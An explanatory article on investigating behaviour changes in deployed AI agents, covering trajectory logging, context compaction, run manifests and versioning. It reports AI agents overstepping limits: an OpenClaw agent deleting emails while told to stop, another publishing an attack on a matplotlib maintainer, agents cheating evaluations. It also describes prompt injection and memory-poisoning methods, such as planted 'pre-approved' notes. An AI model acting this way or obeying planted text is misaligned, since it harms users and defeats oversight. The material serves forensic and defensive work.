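# Reconstructing when and why a deployed AI agent's behavior changed

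## What it means for a deployed agent's behavior to change

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can use tools, read data and take actions as well as produce text. A deployed agent does this for real users, for example by answering a shop's customers, repairing code or managing a calendar, often with nobody watching each step. Its behavior can change from one week to the next even though its owner has not knowingly altered anything. Someone may have planted text in its memory, a colleague may have edited an instruction file, the agent may have been switched to a new version of the model, or customers may have begun to ask for different things. Reconstructing the change means finding out when it began and which of these events caused it.

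For an investigator, an agent's behavior has changed when it takes a certain action more or less often in response to a certain kind of request. A single odd action is weak evidence of such a change, because a language model can respond to the same text in different ways.

In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs an agent that handles refund requests in about 300 sessions a day, each a conversation with one customer. The agent may refund up to $100 on its own, and anything larger needs staff approval. The limit is a sentence in the agent's written instructions. The refund tool itself will issue larger refunds, since staff approve some of them.

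### The parts of an agent

The model is the core of the agent. It is a very large set of numbers that turns text into more text, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and manages the agent's memory. The settings determine which model version the harness calls and how random the output is. The instructions are standing text about the agent's role and limits, and the memory is text that the agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. Tools let the agent act on the world. The other two parts, the documents that the harness retrieves and the users with their requests, come from outside and change from day to day.

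Most of these parts are visible in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that became popular in early 2026. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines it file by file. One configuration file names the model. A folder of plain text files holds most of the rest, including SOUL.md for the agent's personality and boundaries, USER.md for what it has learned about its owner, MEMORY.md for lasting notes, and a dated log for each day's memories. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, a guide to a similar agent called Hermes, lists SOUL.md as the first item in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. A sample OpenClaw system prompt in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) is written in ordinary English apart from the command names, and contains a list of permitted tools, a rule to pause and ask when instructions conflict,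 and four commands for the assistant's own software.

Rewriting a tool's description can also change what an agent does, even if the tool's code stays the same. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes each of OpenClaw's "skills" as a script that does the work and a written description of how to use it, and the agent selects a skill by its description.

### One model call, step by step

Suppose a customer asks the refund agent for $140 back on a broken lamp.

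1. The harness receives the message and opens a session. In some agents a timer can do this as well, with no user present.
2. The harness searches the memory for notes that resemble the message and copies out the closest matches.
3. It retrieves documents, here the customer's order and the refund policy.
4. It joins the instructions, the tool descriptions, the memory notes, the documents, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text. This is the assembled context, the exact text that goes to the model for one call.
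5. It sends the assembled context to the model, together with the settings.
6. The model returns text, which is either a reply to the customer or a tool call: the name of the refund tool, an order number and an amount.
7. If the text is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and returns to step 4. The loop ends when the model produces a final reply.
8. After the session the harness writes new notes to memory, where step 2 can find them next time.

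By step 5, the retailer's $100 rule and the customer's email are part of the same text. Labels may mark which is which, but the model can still ignore them. The path from step 8 back to step 2 also lets a sentence from one customer's email turn up in another customer's session.

### The kinds of change

In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads as data, and the agent follows them. This takes little skill. *MATRA* (2026), a threat model of an OpenClaw agent that handles support email for a booking platform, uses the example of a malicious customer, who already has a legitimate way to contact the agent and needs only a convincing message. The injection's effect ends with the session unless the harness stores the injected text.

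In memory poisoning, an attacker plants content in an agent's memory or knowledge base, and the agent acts on it later. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misrepresents a user's preference so that the agent sends outgoing invoices to an address the attacker chose. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the false preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has dropped out of its input.

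Instructions and tools also change because somebody edits them. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists the possible editors as the agent itself, its subagents (helpers it starts for a subtask), its human owner, and an attacker who steers the agent through prompt injection. The edited file can also be on a machine the owner doesn't control. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found that agents there fetch an instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it step by step. Whoever controls that server can redirect all of them with one edit.

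A new model version or a changed setting alters how an agent responds to the same text. It can also cause the agent to lose context. A model accepts a limited amount of text in one call, and when a long session exceeds that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit a rule that the user gave on the first day. For the OpenClaw agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the limit was 200,000 tokens (word fragments) for Claude models and 128,000 for GPT 5.4. Switching an agent from Claude to GPT 5.4 would therefore trigger the first summary after over a third less text.

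Some apparent changes in an agent's behavior reflect only a different mix of requests. The number of over-limit refunds in a week depends on how many customers ask for more than $100 and how often the agent grants those requests without approval. If a sale on expensive goods doubles the number of these requests and the agent grants them at the same rate, over-limit refunds double even though the agent has not changed.

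Investigators use "drift" for any change in behavior, gradual or sudden, that no attacker caused. A model update, a careless edit or a lost rule can produce it. Different kinds of change leave different traces, mostly in the trajectory log, which records the agent's steps in order. The OpenClaw details in the table come from Gruber and Hilgert.

| Kind of change | Trace |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The planted text appears in a message or tool result shortly before the odd action |
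| Memory poisoning | A memory note repeats outside material from an earlier session |
| Edited instruction or tool | Two saved copies differ; OpenClaw's session transcript shows the edit only if the agent made it with its own tools |
| Model or settings update | A model-change event in the transcript, or a difference between two backups of the configuration file |
| Lost context | A "compaction" entry in the transcript at the point where a summary replaced older text |
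| Different mix of requests | No difference in any file; the requests in the log differ in kind or number |

### Entry, onset and detection

An investigator has to establish three dates. Entry is when the cause came into the system, onset is when behavior first changed, and detection is when someone noticed the change. The entry point is the place where the causal content first came in, such as a particular email.

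Yang and colleagues' notation shows why entry and onset can happen in different sessions. They number an agent's sessions and write *M*ₜ for the state of its memory after session *t*. The harness writes to memory after each session, so *M*ₜ depends on *M*ₜ₋₁ and on what happened in session *t*. It reads memory before each session, so the notes available in session *t* come from *M*ₜ₋₁ and depend on the user's request. If poison arrives in session *t*₀, it cannot act through memory before session *t*₀ + 1. Onset is the first later session in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim, and the definitions don't limit how much later that is. In their benchmark, the attacker's only action is to add text to a single tool result once. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though to very different degrees.

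How long a poisoned note takes to affect an agent's behavior depends largely on when the agent retrieves it. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a note lies dormant until a user makes a request close to the one the attacker anticipated, such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls the delayed version "sleeper memory poisoning" and describes planted memories that re-emerge across several later conversations. If one request in 1,500 resembles the note closely enough to retrieve it, an agent with 300 one-request sessions a day will meet the first such request after about five days on average, though it could take two weeks.

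A model update has no such dormancy because it affects every call from the first. Its onset can still look late if the new version behaves differently only on rare requests. Detection can also lag behind onset because a single $140 refund looks like any other that staff have approved, and the problem may be visible only in a monthly total.

### Why ordinary computer forensics falls short

On an ordinary computer, an examiner can treat a trace as evidence of an action because the same action in the same program leaves the same trace. To test how far this holds for an agent, Gruber and Hilgert ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine, saved an image of the disk after each action and compared successive images. Configuration files, credentials and folder layouts were the same from run to run. The agent's choice of tools, its reasoning text and the memories it wrote varied, even when the researchers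 fixed every variable they could control. For example, the agent could handle a request for a reminder by scheduling a job or by editing a file of periodic tasks, depending on the context the model had received. Gruber and Hilgert attribute the variation to randomness in the model's output, small differences in the assembled context and outside services that respond differently each time. Standard methods can therefore still establish that a file changed on a certain day, but they are much weaker at explaining why the agent acted as it did. The variation also complicates any attempt to replay a run.

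OpenClaw does not store the assembled context, and it deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours. An investigator who arrives a week later has the session transcripts but has to infer what else the context contained.

The other difficulty is that the harmful object may be a sentence. An examiner can compare malicious software with known samples, but a planted instruction is ordinary prose in an email or a note. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes this problem in AI tools that help examiners read seized disks, where text that a human would read as a claim can act as an instruction to the model. In its demonstrations, which used locally run models, plain text on a disk image was enough to make a model relabel photographs that it could not see. In another demonstration, the model identified the note as planted, considered it and complied anyway.

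### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires any new code to have a human behind it who understands the change. On 11 February an attack on him of about 1,100 words appeared on the agent's website, accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his "little fiefdom". He described the episode the next day in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). Nobody knew who ran the agent. In a later post on his blog, Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward and, in particular, to share the history of the agent's SOUL.md file.

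The operator came forward anonymously and released the file, which Shambaugh reprinted on The Shamblog. It includes the heading "Don't stand down", with advice to push back against humans who "bully or intimidate you", and another heading, "Champion Free Speech". It contains no trick for getting round a model's safety training. By the operator's account, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and his messages were five or ten words long. He also said he did not order the attack or read it before it appeared. He did not know when the passages under those two headings were added or changed.

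That gap matters because the agent could have written the lines itself. OpenClaw's default personality file contains an invitation for the agent to update it and a request to tell the user about any change. Shambaugh considered two possibilities. In one, the operator wrote a combative file, and misspellings such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest a human author. In the other, the agent rewrote its own file bit by bit, perhaps after its early time on Moltbook, and many of the lines read like machine prose. He gave the two a combined probability of 75 percent and thought the truth lay somewhere between them. He gave 20 percent to an operator who directed or approved the attack, and 5 percent to a human acting without an agent.

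A version history of the file, with a dated copy for each edit and a note of who made it, would have settled the choice between the first two. It would have shown whether "Don't stand down" was there on the first day, was added after Moltbook or was added on the eve of the attack, and whether the agent or a person added it. A similar history of the configuration would have shown which model was running on 11 February, which is uncertain because the operator rotated between models from several providers. Some of this evidence probably existed, since OpenClaw's transcripts keep the edits an agent makes with its own tools. But the operator's closing notice, as quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, announced the permanent deletion of the agent's virtual machine. Of the three dates, onset was 11 February, detection came within about a day, and entry remains unknown. *Behavioral Determinants*,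 published that May, cites the episode as its reason for denying its agents write access to their own SOUL.md.

The file's history could not have shown whether a human gave the order that night. The Shamblog used the agent's public activity record on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, to reconstruct a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, with the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence of autonomy. A skeptic on Hacker News replied that activity before and after a post does not reveal who wrote it. The objection is sound, because although the stretch makes it very likely that a program ran the account, the operator could still have sent one message. Shambaugh told Jim Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that someone could have steered the agent part of the time, though he thought it more likely than not that the operator was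 hands-off. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* referred only to "the alleged AI agent". A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026) pointed out that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without the prompt, which a complete trajectory log would have included.

### The refund agent in September

The retailer's case is less dramatic but has more possible causes. On 2 September a customer's email contains a false statement that a refund is "pre-approved", and the harness stores it as a note in the agent's memory. On 9 September an updated model goes into service. On 12 September someone edits the description of one of the agent's tools. On 20 September staff notice too many refunds above $100. The agent has handled about 5,400 sessions since the email arrived.

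Each of the three events could have raised the number. The agent could mistake the note for the approval that its instructions require. The new model may give the $100 sentence less weight than the old one did, and the new wording of the tool description may make larger payments look permissible. More customers may also have been asking for large refunds. *Behavioral Determinants* could separate such causes because it varied only the personality file in one experiment, only the model in another and only the operating rules in a third. At the retailer, by contrast, two changes happened three days apart, with the note already in memory.

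Of the three dates, staff know only the detection date. Knowing the onset date would help narrow down the possible causes, since a cause cannot come after its effect. If over-limit refunds began to rise on 5 September, neither the new model nor the edited description can have started the rise. If the rise began on 13 September, all three events remain possible causes, because the note may not have affected the agent's behavior until then.

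## What to record at each step of an agent's run

To find when over-limit refunds began to rise, the retailer's staff have to trace what led to individual refunds. Because the model keeps nothing between calls, the explanation for a $140 refund lies in the model itself, the text and settings that the harness sent, or the tool call that followed. To support an investigation, a trajectory log needs a record of every model call and every tool call, with enough detail to reconstruct each step.

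### The fields of a record

| Field | What to store | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled context | The exact text of the call, after the harness has added, cut or summarized anything | Was the $100 rule in front of the model when it issued the refund? |
| Model and sampling settings | Version requested, version that answered, temperature (how random the output is), seed if any | Did the same model answer before and after the change? |
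| Reasoning settings | The effort level or token allowance for reasoning before the answer | Did the agent stop checking orders because it had less room to reason? |
| Tool descriptions | The wording in this call, which may differ from the wording in today's code | What did the model read about the refund tool that day? |
| Retrieved items | Identifier, version and relevance score of each document | Why did this version of the refund policy reach the model? |
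| Memory reads and writes | Each note's identifier and text, with its score when read and its source when written | Which earlier session supplied the sentence the agent relied on? |
| Tool arguments and full result | Everything the agent sent to the tool and everything that came back | Did the agent misread the price, or did the order system return a wrong one? |
| Identity and permission | The account that ran the tool, the person it acted for, and any approval | Had a member of staff approved this refund? |
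| Timestamps and identifiers | Start and end of each step, with session and call numbers | Did this refund come before or after the edit of 12 September? |

The model field needs both the name in the request and the name of the version that handled the request, because the requested name is often an alias such as "latest" and the provider chooses the version. Values that stay the same throughout a run, such as the harness version, can go in a run manifest that each record refers to.

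Tool results are worth keeping in full because an unnoticed tool failure can look like a change in the agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer support agent that looks up each customer's order history. When a rate limit blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice. If the log keeps only the first line of each result, an investigator can see that the advice got worse but not why.

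It is easy to record too little about who was involved in an action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the actor that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. An entry that names only the agent's account shows which credential was used to access the payment system, but not whether anyone with the authority to approve the $140 refund had done so. This matters a good deal for the retailer because its refund tool issues large refunds whether or not staff have approved them.

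Ezell and colleagues based their list of records on a theory of what causes incidents. They distinguish system factors (training, standing instructions and the harness), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters) and "cognitive errors" (visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act). They matched each kind of information to the causes it can help identify. User prompts and tool versions help identify only contextual factors, while the model's outputs, written reasoning and settings help identify all three.

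They ask developers and deployers to store, by default, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and anonymized user and session identifiers. They also want a change log for each new model version and for the harness code, and a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. A published incident report could include a redacted version of the logs, while the company keeps the full logs for investigators who ask.

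Ezell and colleagues' case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by emailing hidden instructions. With only the public advisories and no such logs, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The list is a proposal, drawn largely from practice in fields such as aviation, and nobody has yet shown that it is sufficient. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent.

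### Why the prompt template is not enough

A prompt template is the fixed text of a model call, with gaps for the customer's message, the documents and the memory notes. A team that saves only its templates can recover the standing instructions but not what filled the gaps. The retrieved text varies by request, and the store it comes from changes from day to day.

The harness also removes text. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes pruning, which keeps the name and arguments of an old tool call but replaces its output with a short placeholder. Compaction replaces older text with a summary written by a model, typically once a session has filled 90 to 95 percent of the model's context window.

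*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the agent no longer acts on the full history, though that history may survive on disk. A saved transcript can therefore mislead an investigator, who may find a user's rule at the top and assume that the model still had it in its context at the end.

### Compaction as a cause of changed behavior

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced her account with a screenshot of the conversation, in which she asks the agent what it is doing at 6:00 pm and tells it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while it keeps running deletion commands. She ran to the computer to stop it. By her account, the same request had worked on a small test inbox,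 but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and the resulting summary left out her instruction.

That explanation is first-hand, though Yue was not sure it was complete. Someone suggested to her that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She replied that she had deleted every such line she could find beforehand but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The public incident databases do not establish whether her explanation is complete. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* relies on Yue's report and describes the agent as attempting to delete emails, while the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes it as deleting hundreds. The assembled context from just before and just after the compaction would show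 whether her instruction had been dropped and whether a "be proactive" line remained.

An experiment makes her explanation more plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox task and constraint. The harness compacted the session at 100,000 tokens, and the researchers then sent a message that told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but in 30 of them it did so afterwards. The summary had dropped the constraint in 28 of those 30.

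The summaries kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the summary omitted the constraint. Repeating the constraint in the next message cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One summary also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam email, which suggests that how a summary describes the task matters, as well as which rules it omits.

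Whether an agent still follows a rule after compaction depends heavily on where the rule sits. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule and a later request to break it. No model broke a rule while the full history was in view, but after compaction the models broke rules in 30 percent of runs. Violations of one rule, which forbade purchases above $100, rose by 43 percentage points. In a further test on three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness left intact. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory note and 33 when it was in a tool's output.

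Compaction is unlikely to have caused the extra refunds if the retailer's harness sends the full standing instructions, including the $100 limit, with every call. Chen's summaries were also deliberately short, and violations fell from 28 to 7 percent as the maximum summary length rose from 15 to 300 words.

Chen also found that the model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of runs when it continued from its own summary and in 53 percent when it continued from DeepSeek's, though there were only 15 runs per condition. Some harnesses use a cheaper model to write summaries, so the record of a compaction should name the model that wrote the summary and include the text before and after compaction. Otherwise, an investigator may blame the wrong model.

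Summaries lose instructions at widely varying rates, so an investigator cannot assume one. Wang and colleagues planted constraints in long histories and found that summaries kept 17 percent of them on average. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept about 81 percent of 269 constraints. Those summaries dropped 6 percent of the requirements for the product, but 36 percent of the instructions on how to work and 37 percent of the instructions on what to leave alone.

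Losing a rule also doesn't necessarily cause the behavior the rule forbade. In the same study, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one rule, and nearly two were missing by the tenth. But the agents that cheated started before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules could not have prompted the cheating. Without timestamps, it would have looked like the cause.

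### Where to capture the record

The most obvious place for a recorder is in the application's harness. It can record why the harness chose a memory note, what score a document received and which customer the session belonged to only if it runs there. But errors in the harness can also make the log wrong. If the harness logs the text and then cuts it to fit, the log can include a rule that the model never received. The recorder also misses changes made on the provider's servers. Salle and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface can summarize a conversation there, or clear old tool results and reasoning.

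A gateway relays requests between the agent and the model provider. It can copy each request exactly as sent, after any last-minute cuts by the harness. A memory note appears in that copy as ordinary text, so the copy doesn't show how the note got there. The gateway also misses tools that run on the agent's own machine and calls that reach the provider by another route.

A recorder at the operating-system level, such as AgentSight, can log the programs an agent starts, the files it changes and the connections it opens. It can catch a file deletion that the agent's own report leaves out. However, a record of a changed file doesn't show which instruction led to the change. Most network traffic is also encrypted, so the recorder has to read it before encryption or do without the content. A refund processed on a payment company's server appears only as a connection to that company.

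The model provider sees the text that reached the model, the model version that responded and any compaction on the provider's side. It does not see the memory store or what a tool did on the customer's machine, and it may not keep its copy for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they store nothing by default. With a 30-day limit, the provider's copy of the call in which the agent first read the email of 2 September would disappear on 2 October, twelve days after the retailer's staff noticed the problem. Until then, the retailer could use it only if the provider agreed to hand it over.

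Each recorder misses different things, so a second one is most useful when it does not depend on the first. Two logs from the same harness repeat the same error, but a mismatch between the application's log and the gateway's copy shows that something changed the text on the way. Altering both is also harder for an intruder or the agent itself. The retailer's payment company already keeps an independent ledger of every refund. The ledger can confirm that $140 left the account at a certain time even if the agent's log is wrong or missing, but it does not record why.

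### What the OpenTelemetry conventions capture

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records software produces about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a model call. Its conventions for generative AI standardize field names so different tools can read one another's records.

These conventions leave content out by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* calls for the names of the requested model and the model that answered, the temperature, the token counts and the name of any tool. Messages, standing instructions, tool arguments, tool results and retrieved items are "opt-in". The stated reasons are that this content is often sensitive and large. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the one setting a developer can use to turn on content capture in Microsoft's VS Code Copilot.

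By default, the record of a $140 refund would show that the agent called the refund tool and when, but it would omit the amount because that is one of the tool's arguments. Staff therefore could not count the over-limit refunds from these records. The default record might still capture the edit of 12 September, because the conventions recommend storing a tool's description with each call where one is available. A sudden fall in input tokens within a session could be a sign of compaction, but it would not show what the summary lost.

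For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it on the span. Teams can then restrict access to customers' messages more tightly than access to timings. Even with content recording switched on, the recording software may shorten or filter messages. Many systems also keep only a sample of their spans, although OpenTelemetry advises sending content to separate storage whether or not the sampler keeps the span. For retrieved documents, the recommended minimum is an identifier and a score, which is little help if someone has since rewritten the document.

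The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are still changing. Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and that, as of 21 August, they were still labeled "Development" and had no official release. In April 2026, the field lists for model calls, retrieval and tool calls had no place for reasoning effort, memory or the identity behind an action, though memory operations have since been added. A team that adopts the conventions should save the version number with its records and add its own fields for anything they lack, particularly the approval behind a refund.

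### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or call a tool. If the refund agent writes that a refund is pre-approved and then pays it, there is good reason to suspect that the planted note caused the payment, but the written reasoning doesn't prove it.

Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Ezell and colleagues, found that an OpenAI agent had written a plan in its reasoning to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. Some evidence also suggests that later steps depend on the reasoning text. When Salle and colleagues removed earlier reasoning from the history before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on a test of replicating research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6's score did not fall. The test used only three papers with two runs each, and it shows that the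 reasoning held useful information, not that it accurately explained why the model acted.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produces its answer. Baker and colleagues found that strong training pressure on the reasoning, such as penalties for writing about cheating, can teach a model to hide the behavior. Reasoning that never mentions the planted note is therefore weak evidence that the note had no effect. Gruber and Hilgert also observed that an OpenClaw agent's reasoning text varied between runs under fixed conditions, which is another reason not to rely on a single passage.

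An investigator can check most of what the agent's reasoning suggests against other recorded fields. If the reasoning mentions an approval, the assembled context shows whether it was there, and the memory record shows where it came from. To find out whether the approval changed the agent's behavior, the investigator needs an experiment, whose result doesn't depend on what the model wrote about its motives. In Chen's experiment, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when its summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen restored the rule to the same summary.

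The reasoning is still worth saving, and the harness should save it immediately, since some harnesses and providers clear it from the history as a session grows. The harness should also record whether the provider returned the full reasoning or a summary.

### One record from the refund agent

On 17 September, a customer of the hypothetical retailer asks for a $140 refund for a broken lamp, and the agent issues it. The record below combines the model call with the tool call that followed it.

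| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Session and call | 142nd session of 17 September, model call 1, tool call 1 |
| Time of model call | 11:20:04 to 11:20:09 UTC |
| Assembled context | 6,200 tokens, full text in separate storage; includes the $100 rule; no compaction |
| Model | "latest" requested; the version of 9 September answered |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, no seed, low reasoning effort |
| Refund tool's description | "Issues a refund of any approved amount" (wording of 12 September) |
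| Retrieved items | Order 58213, found by number; refund policy, version 7, score 0.91 |
| Memory read | Note 412, score 0.84: "Refund for damaged item is pre-approved"; source: customer email, 2 September |
| Written reasoning | "The refund is pre-approved, so staff approval is not needed"; returned in full |
| Tool arguments | Order 58213, $140 |
| Tool result | "Refund issued", $140, at 11:20:10 UTC |
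| Identity and permission | Agent's own account, acting for the customer; no upper limit on payments; no staff approval on file |
| Memory write | None |
| Independent record | Payment company's ledger: $140 at 11:20:10 UTC |

Staff can see from this record that nobody approved the refund and that the $100 rule was still in the context. The reasoning refers to note 412, and the memory field shows that the note came from the email of 2 September. But the same call also used the new model and the new tool description, and the words "any approved amount" may have made the false approval more persuasive. Staff can use the saved context to replay the call without the note, with the old description, or on the old model if the provider still offers it.

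## Versioning instructions, memory, tools and models

The record of the lamp refund shows what one call contained. To find out what had changed by then, staff have to compare it with earlier runs. Comparing full records is slow because every context contains a different customer and order. Some components, such as the refund tool's code and the notes that the agent did not retrieve, never appear in the context. Staff can avoid both problems by keeping a run manifest, a short list of the version of every component in force, for each run.

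### Building a run manifest

The harness can build a manifest in three steps.

1. It computes a hash of each component, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents of a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a different one.
2. It saves the component in a store under that hash, unless the store already has a copy.
3. It writes the list of hashes, with the time and session number, into the run's trajectory log.

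If the refund agent's instructions stay the same for 30 days, the store needs only one copy of them, and about 9,000 manifests refer to it. *AgentDFIR*, a small open-source tool for investigating coding agents, arranges its evidence this way. It names each file by its hash, saves identical files once and lists the original locations in a separate manifest. But it normally collects files after something has gone wrong, when older versions may be gone, so the retailer's harness has to save each version while that version is in use.

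A hash also changes when the difference is trivial. If a program writes the same settings in a different order each time, their hash changes on every run, which makes real changes hard to spot. The usual remedy is to sort the fields and drop timestamps before hashing. Text that goes to the model should keep its exact form, since its order and punctuation can affect the response.

The table compares the manifests from the refund agent's last run on each of three days. It shows only the first four characters of each hash.

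| Component | 8 September | 9 September | 12 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Instructions | b90a | b90a | b90a |
| Settings | 4d22 | 4d22 | 4d22 |
| Model requested | "latest" | "latest" | "latest" |
| Model that answered | August version | Version of 9 September | Version of 9 September |
| Refund tool's description | e3f8 | e3f8 | 51bc |
| Refund tool's code | 9a07 | 9a07 | 9a07 |
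| Refund policy | 2f6d | 2f6d | 2f6d |
| Latest memory entry | 470 | 481 | 509 |

Six of the nine rows are the same on all three days, so staff can set those components aside for now. The remaining possible causes are the new model, the new tool description and whatever the agent added to its memory. Staff can look up e3f8 and 51bc in the store and read both wordings. They can also date each change to within about five minutes on average, because it falls between two consecutive manifests and the agent runs 300 sessions a day.

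The memory row contains an entry number because the agent adds notes every day, so a hash of the whole memory would never match. Between 8 and 12 September the agent added 39 entries, numbered 471 to 509. The planted note is number 412, which was already in memory on 8 September, so a comparison starting on that date would miss it. Starting from 1 September would include it, but nobody knows at the outset how far back to start, because a note can have no effect for weeks. Staff should therefore list the notes that the agent retrieved before the suspicious refunds, however old those notes are.

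### Instructions: two incidents at xAI

Instructions are short text files that ordinary version-control software handles well, but it is hard to ensure that every change goes through that software. In 2025, changes to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, twice bypassed the company's controls or its public record.

In May, Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI traced this to an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed xAI's required code review for prompt changes. xAI reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company also promised to publish Grok's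 prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

The statement omitted the wording of the change and the name of the person responsible. Grok's replies attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot can generate that claim from news coverage, so the replies are not evidence of who made the edit. The time is also slightly uncertain because California was on daylight time in May. If "PST" is literal, the edit came at 4:15 AM local time. Timestamps in UTC avoid this ambiguity.

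The July incident, in which Grok posted praise for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on 8 July, had a less obvious cause. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code "upstream" of the bot went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July and added deprecated instructions to the bot's input. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and ran experiments to find the lines responsible. They named three, including one that described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt.

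The public prompt history that xAI had promised in May did not contain the cause. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the line about offending people appears nowhere in it. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. An automatic update that copied only the prompt file would still have missed the line, because other code added it later.

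Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had also edited the system prompt on Monday 7 July, a change that outsiders could see. The new text told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" ones that are substantiated. xAI removed the directive on Tuesday, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Anyone working from the public history would naturally have blamed Monday's edit. xAI instead blamed the lines that the code added, citing experiments that its statement describes only briefly, so an outsider cannot rule out that Monday's edit contributed.

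The manifest should therefore contain a hash of the standing instructions as the model receives them, after all other code has run. For Grok, that hash would have changed at about 11 PM on 7 July even though the prompt file had not. A public repository of prompt files, such as the one xAI still listed as public in 2026, cannot provide this check.

A hash does not show who made a change. *AgentDFIR* can trace each line of an agent's instruction file to the session, agent and tool that wrote it, and show whether a person's request or a tool's output prompted the edit. Such a record might have shown who wrote the combative lines in MJ Rathbun's personality file.

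### Memory: a journal of every change

Memory changes far more often than instructions do, and the agent makes most of the changes itself. An append-only journal, whose existing entries cannot be altered or removed, lists every change in order. Each entry has a number, a time, an operation (add, replace or delete) and the text concerned.

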